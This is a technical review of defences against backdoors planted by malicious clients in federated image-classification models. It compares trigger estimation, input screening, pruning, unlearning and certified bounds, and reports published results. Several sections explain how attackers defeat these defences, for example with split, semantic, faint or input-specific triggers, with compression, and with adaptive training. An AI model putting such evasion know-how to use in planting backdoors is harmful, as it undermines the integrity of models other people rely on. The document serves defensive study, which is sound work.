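Update filters need an honest majority because they compare each client's update with the others. A trigger search uses only the finished weights, so its result doesn't depend on whether one client or 60 planted the backdoor. Extra attackers using the same trigger may make that trigger easier to find, since they strengthen the link between the patch and the target class.

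If the server uses the usual outlier test, most classes must be clean for the defence to work. Malicious clients can undermine this by choosing different target classes. Wang and colleagues could detect at most three backdoored classes out of ten in their digit model, and 24 out of 65 in one of their face models. FUBA may work regardless of the number of malicious clients, as claimed, but if its server relies on such a test, it still depends on the number of backdoored classes. The server could skip the test and send out a pattern for every class, but this would cause many more false alarms.

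The images for the search must also come from a source the attackers don't control. If a malicious client can supply images that already contain its patch, the search doesn't need to add the patch and may return a different pattern.

Enough honest clients must still take part to produce a model worth using. FilterFL, for example, can lose clean accuracy when it discards the models of a malicious majority. A defence that starts after training doesn't discard updates, so the malicious majority has shaped the entire model, including how it behaves on clean inputs and how it responds to a trigger search.

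## Other defences after training: screening inputs without a pattern and repairing the model

A defender without an estimate of the trigger can still screen inputs by altering each one and checking how the model responds, or by monitoring activity inside the network. The defender can also repair the weights, with or without an estimate, so that the trigger stops working for everyone who runs the repaired model.

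### Altering the input

STRIP, from 2019, relies on a trigger overriding almost everything else in an image. The end-user blends the input with many clean images and runs the model on each blend. Blending a picture of a cat with a truck, a ship and a dog usually produces varied predictions. If the cat picture carries a trigger for "bird", the model classifies most of the blends as birds, so STRIP rejects inputs whose predictions vary too little. Februus, from 2020, finds the part of the image that most influenced the prediction, cuts it out, fills the gap with a generative network and runs the model again.

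STRIP needs a set of clean images and many predictions per input. Februus needs access to the network's internals and a generator trained on clean images. An end-user who knew the mask could cover the patch and run the model once more.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which needs no clean images and uses only the model's predictions. A separate network divides the image into regions. TRIM ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, which is probably the main object or the background. It fills in the remaining regions one at a time from their surroundings and runs the model on each result. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then fills in all the suspicious regions together and returns the model's prediction for the cleaned image.

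On CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks, TRIM cut the attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, probably in part because small regions of clean images can also affect the prediction. For example, a cat's head may cover less than a quarter of a picture, and filling it in could easily change the prediction. TRIM did worst against triggers that vary from image to image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned ordinary training data, so none of these models came from federated training.

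Testing regions one by one can also miss triggers. If an image carries two patches and either is enough to produce "bird", covering one leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM may judge both harmless. TRIM did well in a test with two triggers (3.5% attack success), but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that it could miss triggers that interact in this way.

Filling in a region takes about six seconds with a large image generator on a high-end graphics card, but 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm. TRIM tests about four regions per CIFAR-10 image and more than 50 per image on a higher-resolution dataset. To save time, it stores its results and reuses them for similar regions. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about 10% of regions still needed filling in. If the mask were known, the end-user would have to cover only one region, and only on inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

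REFINE, from 2025, uses a trained network to transform every input substantially, without trying to locate the trigger. The defender also reassigns the model's output classes, so the output that used to mean "bird" might now mean "truck". The transforming network learns from clean images to produce inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the new assignment. The trigger is unlikely to survive the transformation in a form the model recognises. But REFINE also transforms every clean input, whereas an end-user who knew the trigger pattern could leave most of them unchanged.

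### Watching for neurons that should be quiet

Some neurons in a backdoored network hardly respond to clean images but become very active when the trigger appears. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) uses these "dormant" neurons to detect triggered inputs. The defender runs a small set of clean images through the finished global model, records the neurons' normal activity and derives a threshold for each class. At inference, the detector rejects a prediction if the activity exceeds the threshold for the predicted class. Separate thresholds make sense because a neuron that is barely active on pictures of trucks may be moderately active on pictures of birds.

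Like other defences that examine only the finished model, the detector works even if the clients' updates are encrypted. However, the clean images must represent what end-users will submit. If none of them shows snow, a neuron that responds to snow will look dormant, and the detector could wrongly flag a snowy photograph.

Mastour and colleagues report that the detector caught 100% of triggered images in a model with 90% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. The abstract doesn't give the share of clean images that the detector rejected, so the result is hard to judge, because a detector that rejected every image would also catch 100%. If triggers are rare, even a 1% false-rejection rate would make most rejections false alarms.

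Neural Cleanse's filter monitors the neurons that respond to a known trigger pattern. A defender without a pattern can't identify those neurons directly and has to assume that the backdoor uses neurons with low activation on clean inputs.

### A second model trained more cautiously

An update filter that removes most malicious updates may only delay the backdoor. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) trained a handwritten-character recognition model for 12,000 rounds, with 3% of the clients in each round malicious. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, including Multi-Krum and FLAME. They call this "backdoor leakage".

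Stopping early helps if attackers are rare. In the same setting, the model reached 99% clean accuracy while the attack still succeeded no more than 1% of the time. With 25% of clients malicious, the model learned the backdoor faster than the main task. Shadow learning, the proposed defence, therefore combines filtering with early stopping and uses two models:

1. The main model learns from all clients, including malicious ones, for as long as training lasts.
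2. The shadow model starts from scratch and learns only from clients that pass a filter. For the filter, each client sends the average internal representation of its images in the target class, and the server discards the outliers. Training stops once accuracy on that class levels off.
3. At inference, the main model classifies every input. If it chooses the target class, the shadow model classifies the input again and its answer is final.

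Most inputs therefore benefit from the main model's longer training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate for shadow learning was 1.4% with 15% of clients malicious and 18.7% with 45%. Every rival defence let through at least 75% of attacks at both levels. With uneven handwriting data, its rates were 3.1% and 11.1%. A more private version, in which clients average over all their images instead of only the target class, failed on the uneven data, with rates from 57% to 74%.

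The paper proves that, in a simplified case, filtering can reduce a malicious share of α to a constant times α³ with 90% probability. The proof assumes that clean and poisoned representations follow bell curves that lie far enough apart, and that enough clients take part. The paper also proves that an early-stopped network with two layers will then usually predict the true class. For ten classes, this second result requires the remaining malicious share to be at most 1/36, or about 2.8%. Both results assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, so they don't cover an attacker who sends a false average to the filter.

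Shadow learning is the hardest of these screening methods to add to a finished model, because the defender must train the shadow model while clients are still available and needs information from each one. The defender must also know the target class or train a shadow model for each candidate class. An estimated trigger would identify the target class, and the defender could then derive a second model from the finished weights to check the original's predictions, as with the corrected network described earlier.

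### Unlearning a trigger

Trigger unlearning uses an estimated trigger to repair the model. The defender adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their true labels and trains the finished model a little further to minimise

mean of ℓ(f(x), y) + mean of ℓ(f(x'), y)

Here x is a clean image, x' is the same image with the estimated trigger, and y is the true label. The clean images are included to preserve clean accuracy. FLIP and FedBAP train on similar examples during the federated rounds, whereas trigger unlearning happens after those rounds.

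In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, honest clients search the current global model for triggers during each round, concentrating on the easiest target for each source class. They keep the results private so that attackers can't evade them. After the last round, clients add these triggers to their own images and fine-tune the model on them so that it unlearns the triggers.

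In the experiments, 40% of clients were malicious. With uneven data, the defence cut the success rate of the strongest attack on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 6.4%, and clean accuracy was 95.4%, about two points lower than without the defence. On clothing images, it cut the success rates of all three attacks to below 0.5%. LFighter, an update filter, stopped every attack when data was even, but two of the three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time when data was uneven. These datasets are easy. The paper's headline figure is less than 3% attack success, but its results include rates of 3.9%, 4.2% and 6.4%.

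Unlearning fails if the search finds the wrong trigger. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, ran Neural Cleanse on models with federated backdoors. It lowered attack success to 3.8% on digits but left it at 94.7% on clothing and 47.9% on CIFAR-10. Their attacks made the model misclassify images from one particular class as another, while the standard search looks for a trigger that works on all classes. This mismatch may explain much of the failure.

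Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating a pattern in the image at all. Their method, in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimates what the trigger does inside the network. Let h(x) be the list of activities in the layer just before the final scores, and w(k) the weights that turn this list into a score for class k. For each class, the defender finds the smallest shift s that moves every clean image into that class:

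minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w(k) − w(j)) · (h(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image x and every other class j

For simplicity, the formula omits any constant added to each score. Suppose the only classes are cat and bird, and the most cat-like image scores 4 points higher for "cat" than for "bird". If w(bird) − w(cat) has length 2, the smallest shift that makes every image a bird has length 4/2 = 2. An unusually small shift marks the target class, much as an unusually small mask does in Neural Cleanse. The defender then fine-tunes the model to label clean images correctly even with the shift added. The search for the shift has a single best solution, which standard software can find, and it doesn't assume the trigger is a patch. The method still needs a small clean dataset, and Iwahana and colleagues developed it for models trained in one place.

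### Pruning and flipping quiet neurons

Pruning needs no trigger estimate. The defender ranks neurons by their average activity on clean images and removes the least active, one at a time, until clean accuracy starts to fall. In federated learning the clean images are on the clients' devices, so Wu and colleagues have the clients rank the neurons. The server averages the ranks or, in another version, counts the clients' votes on which neurons to remove.

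Voting limits how much a few malicious clients can influence pruning. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, ranked from 1 (least active) to 100, and six honest clients all rank the backdoor neuron at 5. Four malicious clients can raise its average rank to 43 by placing it at 100, which may save it from pruning. If the clients instead voted on whether to prune the neuron, the honest clients would win six to four.

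Pruning alone was unreliable. On handwritten digits, it brought the attack success rate below 10% in five of 18 attacks with ranking and in seven with voting. In the other cases, the backdoor shared neurons with normal classification, so pruning reduced clean accuracy before it removed the backdoor. Wu and colleagues therefore also remove extreme weights. They argue that once the redundant neurons are gone, a backdoor needs such weights to outweigh the neurons that support the correct class. The server sets to zero any weight in the last convolutional layer that is too many standard deviations from the layer's mean, starting with a loose limit and tightening it until accuracy drops.

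The next table gives average results for uneven data, where each client has images from only three classes. In the last row, fine-tuning comes between pruning and zeroing.

| Stage | Clothing: attack success | Clothing: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 99.7% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| Pruning | 23.6% | 82.8% | 46.6% | 71.9% |
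| Pruning and zeroing | 1.9% | 82.5% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing | 6.4% | 86.4% | 32.7% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning recovers some accuracy but strengthens the backdoor again, because malicious clients take part in it. Zeroing doesn't depend on the clients' rankings or votes. In a test on digits with more than half the clients malicious, zeroing still removed most of the backdoor when pruning no longer worked.

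FLAIN, by Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), reverses what suspicious neurons have learned instead of deleting them. The server keeps a copy of the initial weights of one layer and calculates how far each weight moved during training. For inputs to that layer that are quiet on clean images, it replaces

w = w(0) + Δw  with  w = w(0) − Δw

If training moved a neuron's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, pruning would set it to 0, but FLAIN sets it to −0.3. When the trigger activates that neuron, it lowers the target class's score instead of raising it. The server gradually flips more neurons until accuracy on its clean images has fallen by a set amount, at most 3.5 points.

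Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN, which involves no retraining, on CIFAR-10 with four of ten clients malicious and 60 clean images per class on the server. With evenly distributed data, FLAIN reduced the average attack success rate to 0.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while pruning the same layer left attack success at 55%. With uneven data, FLAIN reduced attack success from 94.5% to 1.8% and accuracy from 79.1% to 76.0%, while pruning left attack success at 86.7%.

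Attackers can try to evade both methods by training the backdoor into neurons that are also active on clean images. Wu and colleagues found that such attacks made little difference to their defence when 10% of clients were malicious. A known trigger would make this evasion harder, because the defender could measure which neurons respond to it, even if they are also active on clean images. Iwahana and colleagues point out that existing methods often identify the wrong neurons because defenders can't measure that response without triggered images.

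### Repairing with artificial images

Two federated methods generate images for the repair. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP-Fed, which uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. The server generates labelled images from descriptions such as a small aeroplane under a cloudy sky. It adds noise to the image frequencies that visible triggers disturb most.

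In every round, the server first discards client models outside the main cluster, a step that assumes most clients are honest. It then trains the combined model on the artificial images in two steps. One moves the model's internal representation of each class closer to CLIP's, and the other trains the model to give class probabilities similar to CLIP's. CLIP was not trained on the malicious clients' data, so it should not associate their trigger with the target class.

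On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the repair cut a patch attack's success rate from 96.1% to 2.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.5%, presumably because CLIP is a good teacher for everyday objects. CLIP would probably help less with bank transactions or unusual medical scans. Gai and colleagues applied the repair throughout training, so their results don't show how well it would work if the server used it only once at the end.

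*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) repairs the model after training but prepares for the repair during training. Each client looks for suspicious images in its own dataset. One test flags images that stand out along the main direction of variation within their class. Another splits each class into two clusters by neuron activity and flags the smaller cluster. The client trains a small image generator on the flagged images and sends it to the server, which averages the generators.

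After training, the server uses the averaged generator to make 1,000 images that should resemble triggered ones. It fine-tunes the model to give every class the same probability on these images while still classifying 500 clean images correctly. The loss weights the first goal three times as heavily as the second. This only teaches the model to stop favouring the target class, whereas trigger unlearning teaches it the true class of a triggered image.

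With 20% to 40% of clients malicious, SCRUB-FL cut average attack success from 98.4% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 3.9% on traffic signs. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on traffic signs. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left attack success at 9.8% on traffic signs but cut clean accuracy from 96.2% to 42.4%. Neural Cleanse caused a similar drop in clean accuracy.

The weak point is that clients train the generators. Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious clients poison their data but then run the detection and train the generator as instructed. A client that controls its own software could instead send a generator trained on harmless images, leaving the server with little information about the trigger. Honest clients also add noise, because the clustering test flags part of every class even if all the images are clean. Wehbi and colleagues compare the two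 tests for suspicious images but don't check whether random images would work just as well in the repair.

### Choosing between screening and repair

The repair methods differ in what they require from the server. The table lists their results on CIFAR-10 with uneven data, though the networks and attacks differ too much for a ranking.

| Method | Clean images on the server | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
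|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (pruning and zeroing) | A small validation set, or accuracy reports from clients | 87.6%, 13.0% | 72.4%, 71.1% |
| FLAIN | 600 | 94.5%, 1.8% | 79.1%, 76.0% |
| CLIP-Fed | Artificial images only | 96.1%, 2.8% | 78.9%, 81.5% |
| SCRUB-FL | 500 | 98.4%, 4.0% | 81.7%, 77.9% |

Screening doesn't always require less data than repair. TRIM needs no clean images, but the dormant-neuron detector needs a representative set. The repair can rely on the clients instead, as Wu and colleagues allow, but a malicious client could then falsely report that accuracy collapsed after the server pruned the first few neurons, so that the server stops pruning too soon.

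The operator repairs the model once, and the finished model usually runs at the same speed as before. FLAIN requires only repeated accuracy checks on a few hundred images. SCRUB-FL shifts much of the computation to clients, which train a generator for 20 passes through the flagged images in each round they join. Screening adds computation to every input for as long as the model is in use. The addition may be negligible for the dormant-neuron detector, but TRIM could be too slow for a phone or a car.

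Both approaches can reduce accuracy. A repair changes the model's answers for everyone who runs it, including people no attacker would target, while an end-user who considers the risk low can turn screening off or apply it only to inputs from strangers. But a repair also protects end-users who do nothing. Screening protects them only if the operator hosts the model and screens all inputs centrally.

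Screening suits a model that will be trained further better than repair does. Malicious clients can quickly start rebuilding a backdoor, as Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning shows, and backdoor leakage shows that filtering their updates may not be enough over thousands of rounds. An operator who resumes training with the same clients should therefore repeat the repair before releasing the new model. TRIM can keep working on an updated model, although its stored verdicts came from the old one. The dormant-neuron detector needs new thresholds, because training changes which neurons are dormant.

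An operator could combine the two approaches, but some combinations add little. Pruning removes the neurons that the dormant-neuron detector monitors. A backdoor that survives pruning probably relies on neurons that are active on clean images, so the detector would likely miss it too. TRIM is a better choice for a pruned model because it doesn't depend on which neurons carry the backdoor.

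## When the estimated trigger is wrong

An estimated trigger is one mask and one pattern. Giving it to end-users makes sense if the attacker's trigger always looks the same, stays in the same place, is small, works on every input and leads to a single target class. Attackers can break each of these assumptions. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a search may work well on one kind of attack but fail on another, and the defender doesn't know beforehand which kind to expect.

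According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), an estimate that looks little like the real trigger can still be used to repair the model. If the defender knows the target class, unlearning can bring the attack success rate below 30% even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger. An end-user who covers pixels needs a more accurate estimate.

### Triggers that move or change colour

If a patch activates the backdoor wherever it appears in the image, the standard search still returns only one position. That is enough to detect the backdoor, but covering the area marked by the mask will rarely help. A 4×4 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions. A 4×4 mask hides the patch completely in one of them and overlaps it in at most 49. A filter that compares neuron activity is more likely to work, if the patch excites the same neurons in every position.

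Changes of colour may matter less, as Neural Cleanse's activity filter caught randomly coloured versions of a white square. But *Color Matters* (2026) points out that researchers test most federated defences on a few fixed triggers, so it is unclear whether these defences would catch the same object with a different appearance.

### Large and faint triggers

Suppose an attacker blends a pattern into a whole CIFAR-10 image at 10% strength. The mask values add up to 102, compared with 16 for a 4×4 patch. If the clean classes need masks that add up to about 100, the target class no longer stands out, unless the search finds a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor.

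*Checkerboard* (2026) reports that trigger estimation failed on a faint trigger covering the entire image. Neither Neural Cleanse nor DeBackdoor, a detector that needs only the model's outputs, flagged the model, even when DeBackdoor ran in a mode meant for faint triggers. DeBackdoor typically flags a model when an estimated trigger's success rate exceeds 90%. For the true target class, the success rate of its estimated triggers reached only 7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

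Some image-wide triggers are much easier to estimate. In Wang and colleagues' UNICORN experiments, Neural Cleanse's estimate worked on 90.8% of images when the trigger was a fixed pattern blended into the whole image, almost as often as when it was a patch.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

A photo filter or a slight warping changes every image differently, and some attacks generate a new pattern for each input. A search limited to one pattern can at best find one that happens to work on many images.

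The table combines two sets of CIFAR-10 experiments. The success rates come from the UNICORN tests, and the detection counts come from the FeatureRE tests, in which Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Success of Neural Cleanse's estimate | Success of UNICORN's estimate | Backdoored models K-Arm found | Backdoored models FeatureRE found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
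| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 63.6% to 73.9% | 94.6% to 97.5% | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warping | 61.9% | 99.9% | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-specific | Not tested | Not tested | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

K-Arm, which searches for a small pattern in the pixels, detected all of the patch triggers but none of the photo-filter triggers. A defender who relied on it would have declared all 20 models with filter triggers clean.

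### Triggers that belong in the picture

A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as sunglasses. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested two semantic triggers with eight clients, two of them malicious. All eight took part in every round. One backdoor made a model classify people wearing sunglasses as having black hair. The other made a model misread stop signs with a small blue hat above them.

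One of the defences they tested was FilterFL, which estimates triggers from generated images during training.

| Task and network | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FilterFL | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, FilterFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 81.3% | 87.8% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 91.7% | 78.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

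FilterFL did far better against patches in its own tests, but it assumes that models learn triggers faster than ordinary features, which may not be true of sunglasses. Part of the difference also comes from the attack, which Herath and colleagues designed to get past filters. A simpler attack with the same sunglasses succeeded only 62.1% and 57.6% of the time against FilterFL. On traffic signs, FilterFL reached only 78.9% clean accuracy even without malicious clients, so it seems poorly suited to that task.

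Semantic triggers also make alarms harder to interpret. If the trigger is sunglasses, many people will wear them with no intent to attack, so an alarm that correctly detects the trigger is no longer evidence of an attack.

### Several triggers at once

A trigger can satisfy the size assumption and still defeat the search if it consists of several separate patches. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model whose multi-patch trigger covered about 1.5% of the image. Even with the search restricted to a similarly small area, Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong class, "pencil sharpener", with an outlier score of 3.05, and its trigger estimate for the true target class never worked. If one patch has little effect without the others, there is probably too little signal for the search to find the whole trigger.

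Several target classes cause a different problem because the outlier test needs most classes to be clean. FeatureRE avoids comparing classes by checking whether the trigger estimated for each pair of source and target classes works more than 80% of the time. In a test on 20 models, 10 of them with a backdoor that gave every class its own target, it classified 18 correctly.

A backdoor planted with a single trigger may also respond to many other patterns. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several repairs that reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. Other patterns, computed separately for each image, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A standard method for fooling networks worked about as well as their backdoor-specific method, so part of this success may come from weaknesses that clean networks also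 have. Abad and colleagues argue that the backdoor is responsible, because the new patterns shift the network's internal features in much the same direction as the original trigger.

### Triggers split among clients

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated attacks and found that none had compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers all using the complete trigger. Researchers had reported that splitting the trigger makes backdoors stronger and harder to detect, but these effects could therefore have come from having more attackers.

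Their own experiments made that comparison, with four malicious clients among 100. Adding attackers always raised the success rate, but splitting the trigger among a fixed number of them changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. Splitting helped most when the pieces were far apart. It did not help the updates get past filters. Under FLAME on CIFAR-10, the split trigger succeeded 8.8% of the time and the complete one 27.7%.

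Splitting the trigger changes what a defender can find. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. No model needed all the pieces for the backdoor to work. Because the search favours small triggers, it might return just one piece, and an end-user who covered it would leave the others in place.

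Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse's trigger estimates to repair CIFAR-10 models by unlearning with 100 clean images, but they did not test covering. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair.

| Network and layout | Complete trigger | Split trigger, all pieces | Best single piece, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pieces close together | 87.0%, 20.9% | 86.4%, 11.7% | 4.2% |
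| ResNet-18, pieces in the corners | 85.7%, 35.4% | 92.7%, 58.4% | 11.2% |
| VGG-11, pieces close together | 81.1%, 27.7% | 75.4%, 19.0% | 23.3% |

The repair suppressed single pieces along with the full trigger, so the feared outcome of one piece still working after the full trigger had failed did not occur. But the split trigger with pieces in the corners still succeeded more than half the time, even though the estimated triggers had reached a 99% success rate in all 30 models. Lian and colleagues did not determine why the corner layout resists repair. They added these tests after seeing their main results and ran only five seeds per setting.

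Published results against distributed attacks may also overstate how well defences work. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that use the standard distributed attack as a baseline, and none had measured whether single pieces of the trigger still worked.

### Searching one model and running another

A server may search for a trigger in the full-precision model, which stores each weight as a 32-bit number, while users run a compressed copy with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) examined how compression affects backdoors and five defences. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, each with a 3×3 white square as the trigger, then ran the defences on compressed versions of both.

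| Model | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| Traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

After 8-bit compression, none of the five defences detected either backdoor. At full precision, one had detected both, but the other four, including STRIP and a test for dormant neurons, had missed both. Compression therefore reduced detections from two in ten attempts to none.

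In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the estimated trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, and the median was 282.1. In the 8-bit model, the estimated trigger for every class had a size of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the coarser weights, which give the search little information about which direction to move in. Because the sizes are identical, the search may have received no information from the model at all and followed only the size penalty, which is the same for every class. If so, the cause could be how the software handles 8-bit models. The 4-bit models, which Pandey and Ye simulated with full-precision arithmetic, did not fail in the same way on traffic signs.

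Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before compression, which suits a server that estimates the trigger and then distributes it. An estimate from the full-precision model will probably work on an 8-bit copy, since the attacker's trigger works equally well on both, but Pandey and Ye did not test this. Covering the mask needs no adjustment after compression, but a filter based on neuron activity would need a new threshold because compression can shift that activity.

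Searching only the full-precision model is still risky. Pandey and Ye cite earlier attacks in which the backdoor stays dormant until someone compresses the model. It is therefore safer for the server to search both the full-precision and compressed models, using simulated compression if the search fails on the compressed model itself.

### Searching the network's internal features

Estimators that also search the network's internal features, such as FeatureRE, do much better on triggers that differ from image to image. However, FeatureRE represents the trigger as a small network that edits each image, so an end-user gets no fixed patch to cover. The estimate is more useful for repairing the model. FeatureRE's repair method reverses the activity of the suspicious neurons. In tests with filters, warping and input-specific triggers, it cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% with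 almost no loss of clean accuracy.

These estimators need the backdoor's features to be distinct from ordinary ones. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) used BTI-DBF's approach to separate the two kinds of features in models with many different backdoors. Warping and input-specific triggers left prominent features. Several other attacks left much fainter ones, and defences generally did worse against those attacks.

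### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the results above come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. Wang and colleagues also tested FeatureRE against an attacker who knew how it worked and trained the backdoor to blend in with ordinary features. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would score about 50%. Adapting the attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. The seven-point loss of clean accuracy might make an operator suspicious, but in federated learning the operator may not know what accuracy to expect.

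*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defence. Most researchers use simple, visible patches as triggers, and over 73% of the defences were evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. In the review's own experiments, selected defences performed substantially worse on harder datasets and stealthier attacks.

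A fair test of a defence that gives end-users a pattern would show the attacker that pattern and let them search for a different trigger. In FLIP's adaptive test, the attacker instead planted extra triggers found by the defender's own method. Abad, Franch and colleagues came closer by finding alternative triggers, but they tested these on repaired models, with nobody screening the inputs.

### Adding a screen that needs no pattern

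An end-user can also combine the estimated trigger with a screening method that doesn't need one, rejecting any input that either check flags. Suppose the trigger check misses 30% of triggered inputs and the screen misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. If the trigger check also misses every input the screen misses, 20% get through, the same as with the screen alone. Using both checks also raises more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of clean inputs, together they flag almost 10%.

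There is reason to expect these defences to make some of the same mistakes. TRIM did worst against triggers that vary from image to image, which also defeat defences that rely on a single estimated pattern. Wang and colleagues note that STRIP fails when the trigger overlaps the main object, as sunglasses on a face do. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends combining defences against semantic triggers with cleaning of the training data and tests against informed attackers. In federated learning, the clients would have to do that cleaning, and malicious ones could skip it.

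## What can be proved against malicious clients

Most of the evidence for the defences described so far is attack success rates measured for particular attacks, which may not predict how well the defences work against others. Theorems and certificates can support stronger claims. A theorem can show that a defence works if the attacker meets certain assumptions, such as poisoning data in only one round. A certificate covers every attack within a stated bound, such as anything five malicious clients could do, including new attacks.

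FLIP's theorem is conditional, because it assumes a malicious client that doesn't react to the defence. Krum's limit on the number of malicious clients isn't a certificate either. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that rules like Krum can bound how far attackers move the model's weights, but can't guarantee that any prediction stays the same.

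The evidence for estimating a trigger and using it at inference is empirical. FUBA claims to work with any number of malicious clients, but that claim is not a bound on how often an attack succeeds.

### What a theorem about estimated triggers would have to bound

A theorem would first have to specify a family of triggers, for example all fixed patches of up to 25 pixels. The family must include every pattern within that size limit that activates the backdoor, not only the one used in training, because an attacker who sees the published estimate can switch to another pattern.

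A proof would then have to bound the error in the estimated trigger. If the end-user covers pixels, it would have to show that the estimated mask hides enough of the real patch to stop the model from choosing the target class. It would also have to account for the trigger search, which can settle on a poor solution, and hold for weights that an attacker has helped to shape.

The last bound concerns compliance. Suppose the theorem shows that at most a share q of triggered inputs get past end-users who run the defence, and a share c of end-users run it. If attackers target everyone equally, the average attack success rate is at most

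cq + (1 − c)

A better estimate of the trigger can lower q but not the second term.

### Adding noise to the weights

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, prove a bound for a defence that acts both during training and at inference:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. If the resulting list of weights is longer than a set limit, the server shrinks it to that limit.
2. The server adds random noise to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients. It skips the noise in the last round.
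3. At inference, the server uses many copies of the final model, each with different noise, and returns the class that most copies choose. The experiments used 1,000 copies, which the server generates once and reuses for every input.

None of these steps requires individual updates, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

The proof compares the model with the one that the same training would have produced without the attack. Noise blurs the difference between the two. If they are close enough, their noisy copies must favour the same class. The theorem turns this into a radius, which is the largest change to the poisoned training examples that provably leaves the prediction unchanged. For R identical attackers, the radius is approximately

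σ / (R · L · s) × √(−½ ln(1 − (√a − √b)²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise during training, a is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and b is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. L measures how strongly a change to an example can affect training. The attacker's strength, s, is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisons. In the full formula, honest rounds after the attack also improve the guarantee, but the improvement is negligible at the experiments' settings.

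With one attacker among 20 clients, Xie and colleagues' default settings for handwritten digits give σ = 0.01, L = 4.12 and s = 0.00075. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the radius is about 1.29. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, turning two white is a change of size 1.41, and turning a 4×4 patch white is a change of size 4, so the bound covers a one-pixel trigger but not the two larger ones. With four attackers, the radius falls to 0.32, less than a third of the brightness range at a single pixel.

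The experiments measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Adding more noise during training allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy. The radii shrank when there were more attackers or more poisoned examples, or when the attackers scaled up their updates more.

The assumptions are restrictive. All malicious clients must attack together in a single round and train honestly in every other. The loss must be convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. This rules out ordinary neural networks, so Xie and colleagues tested single-layer classifiers. Their value of L covers changes to an example's pixels but not to its label, even though most attackers change labels to plant a backdoor.

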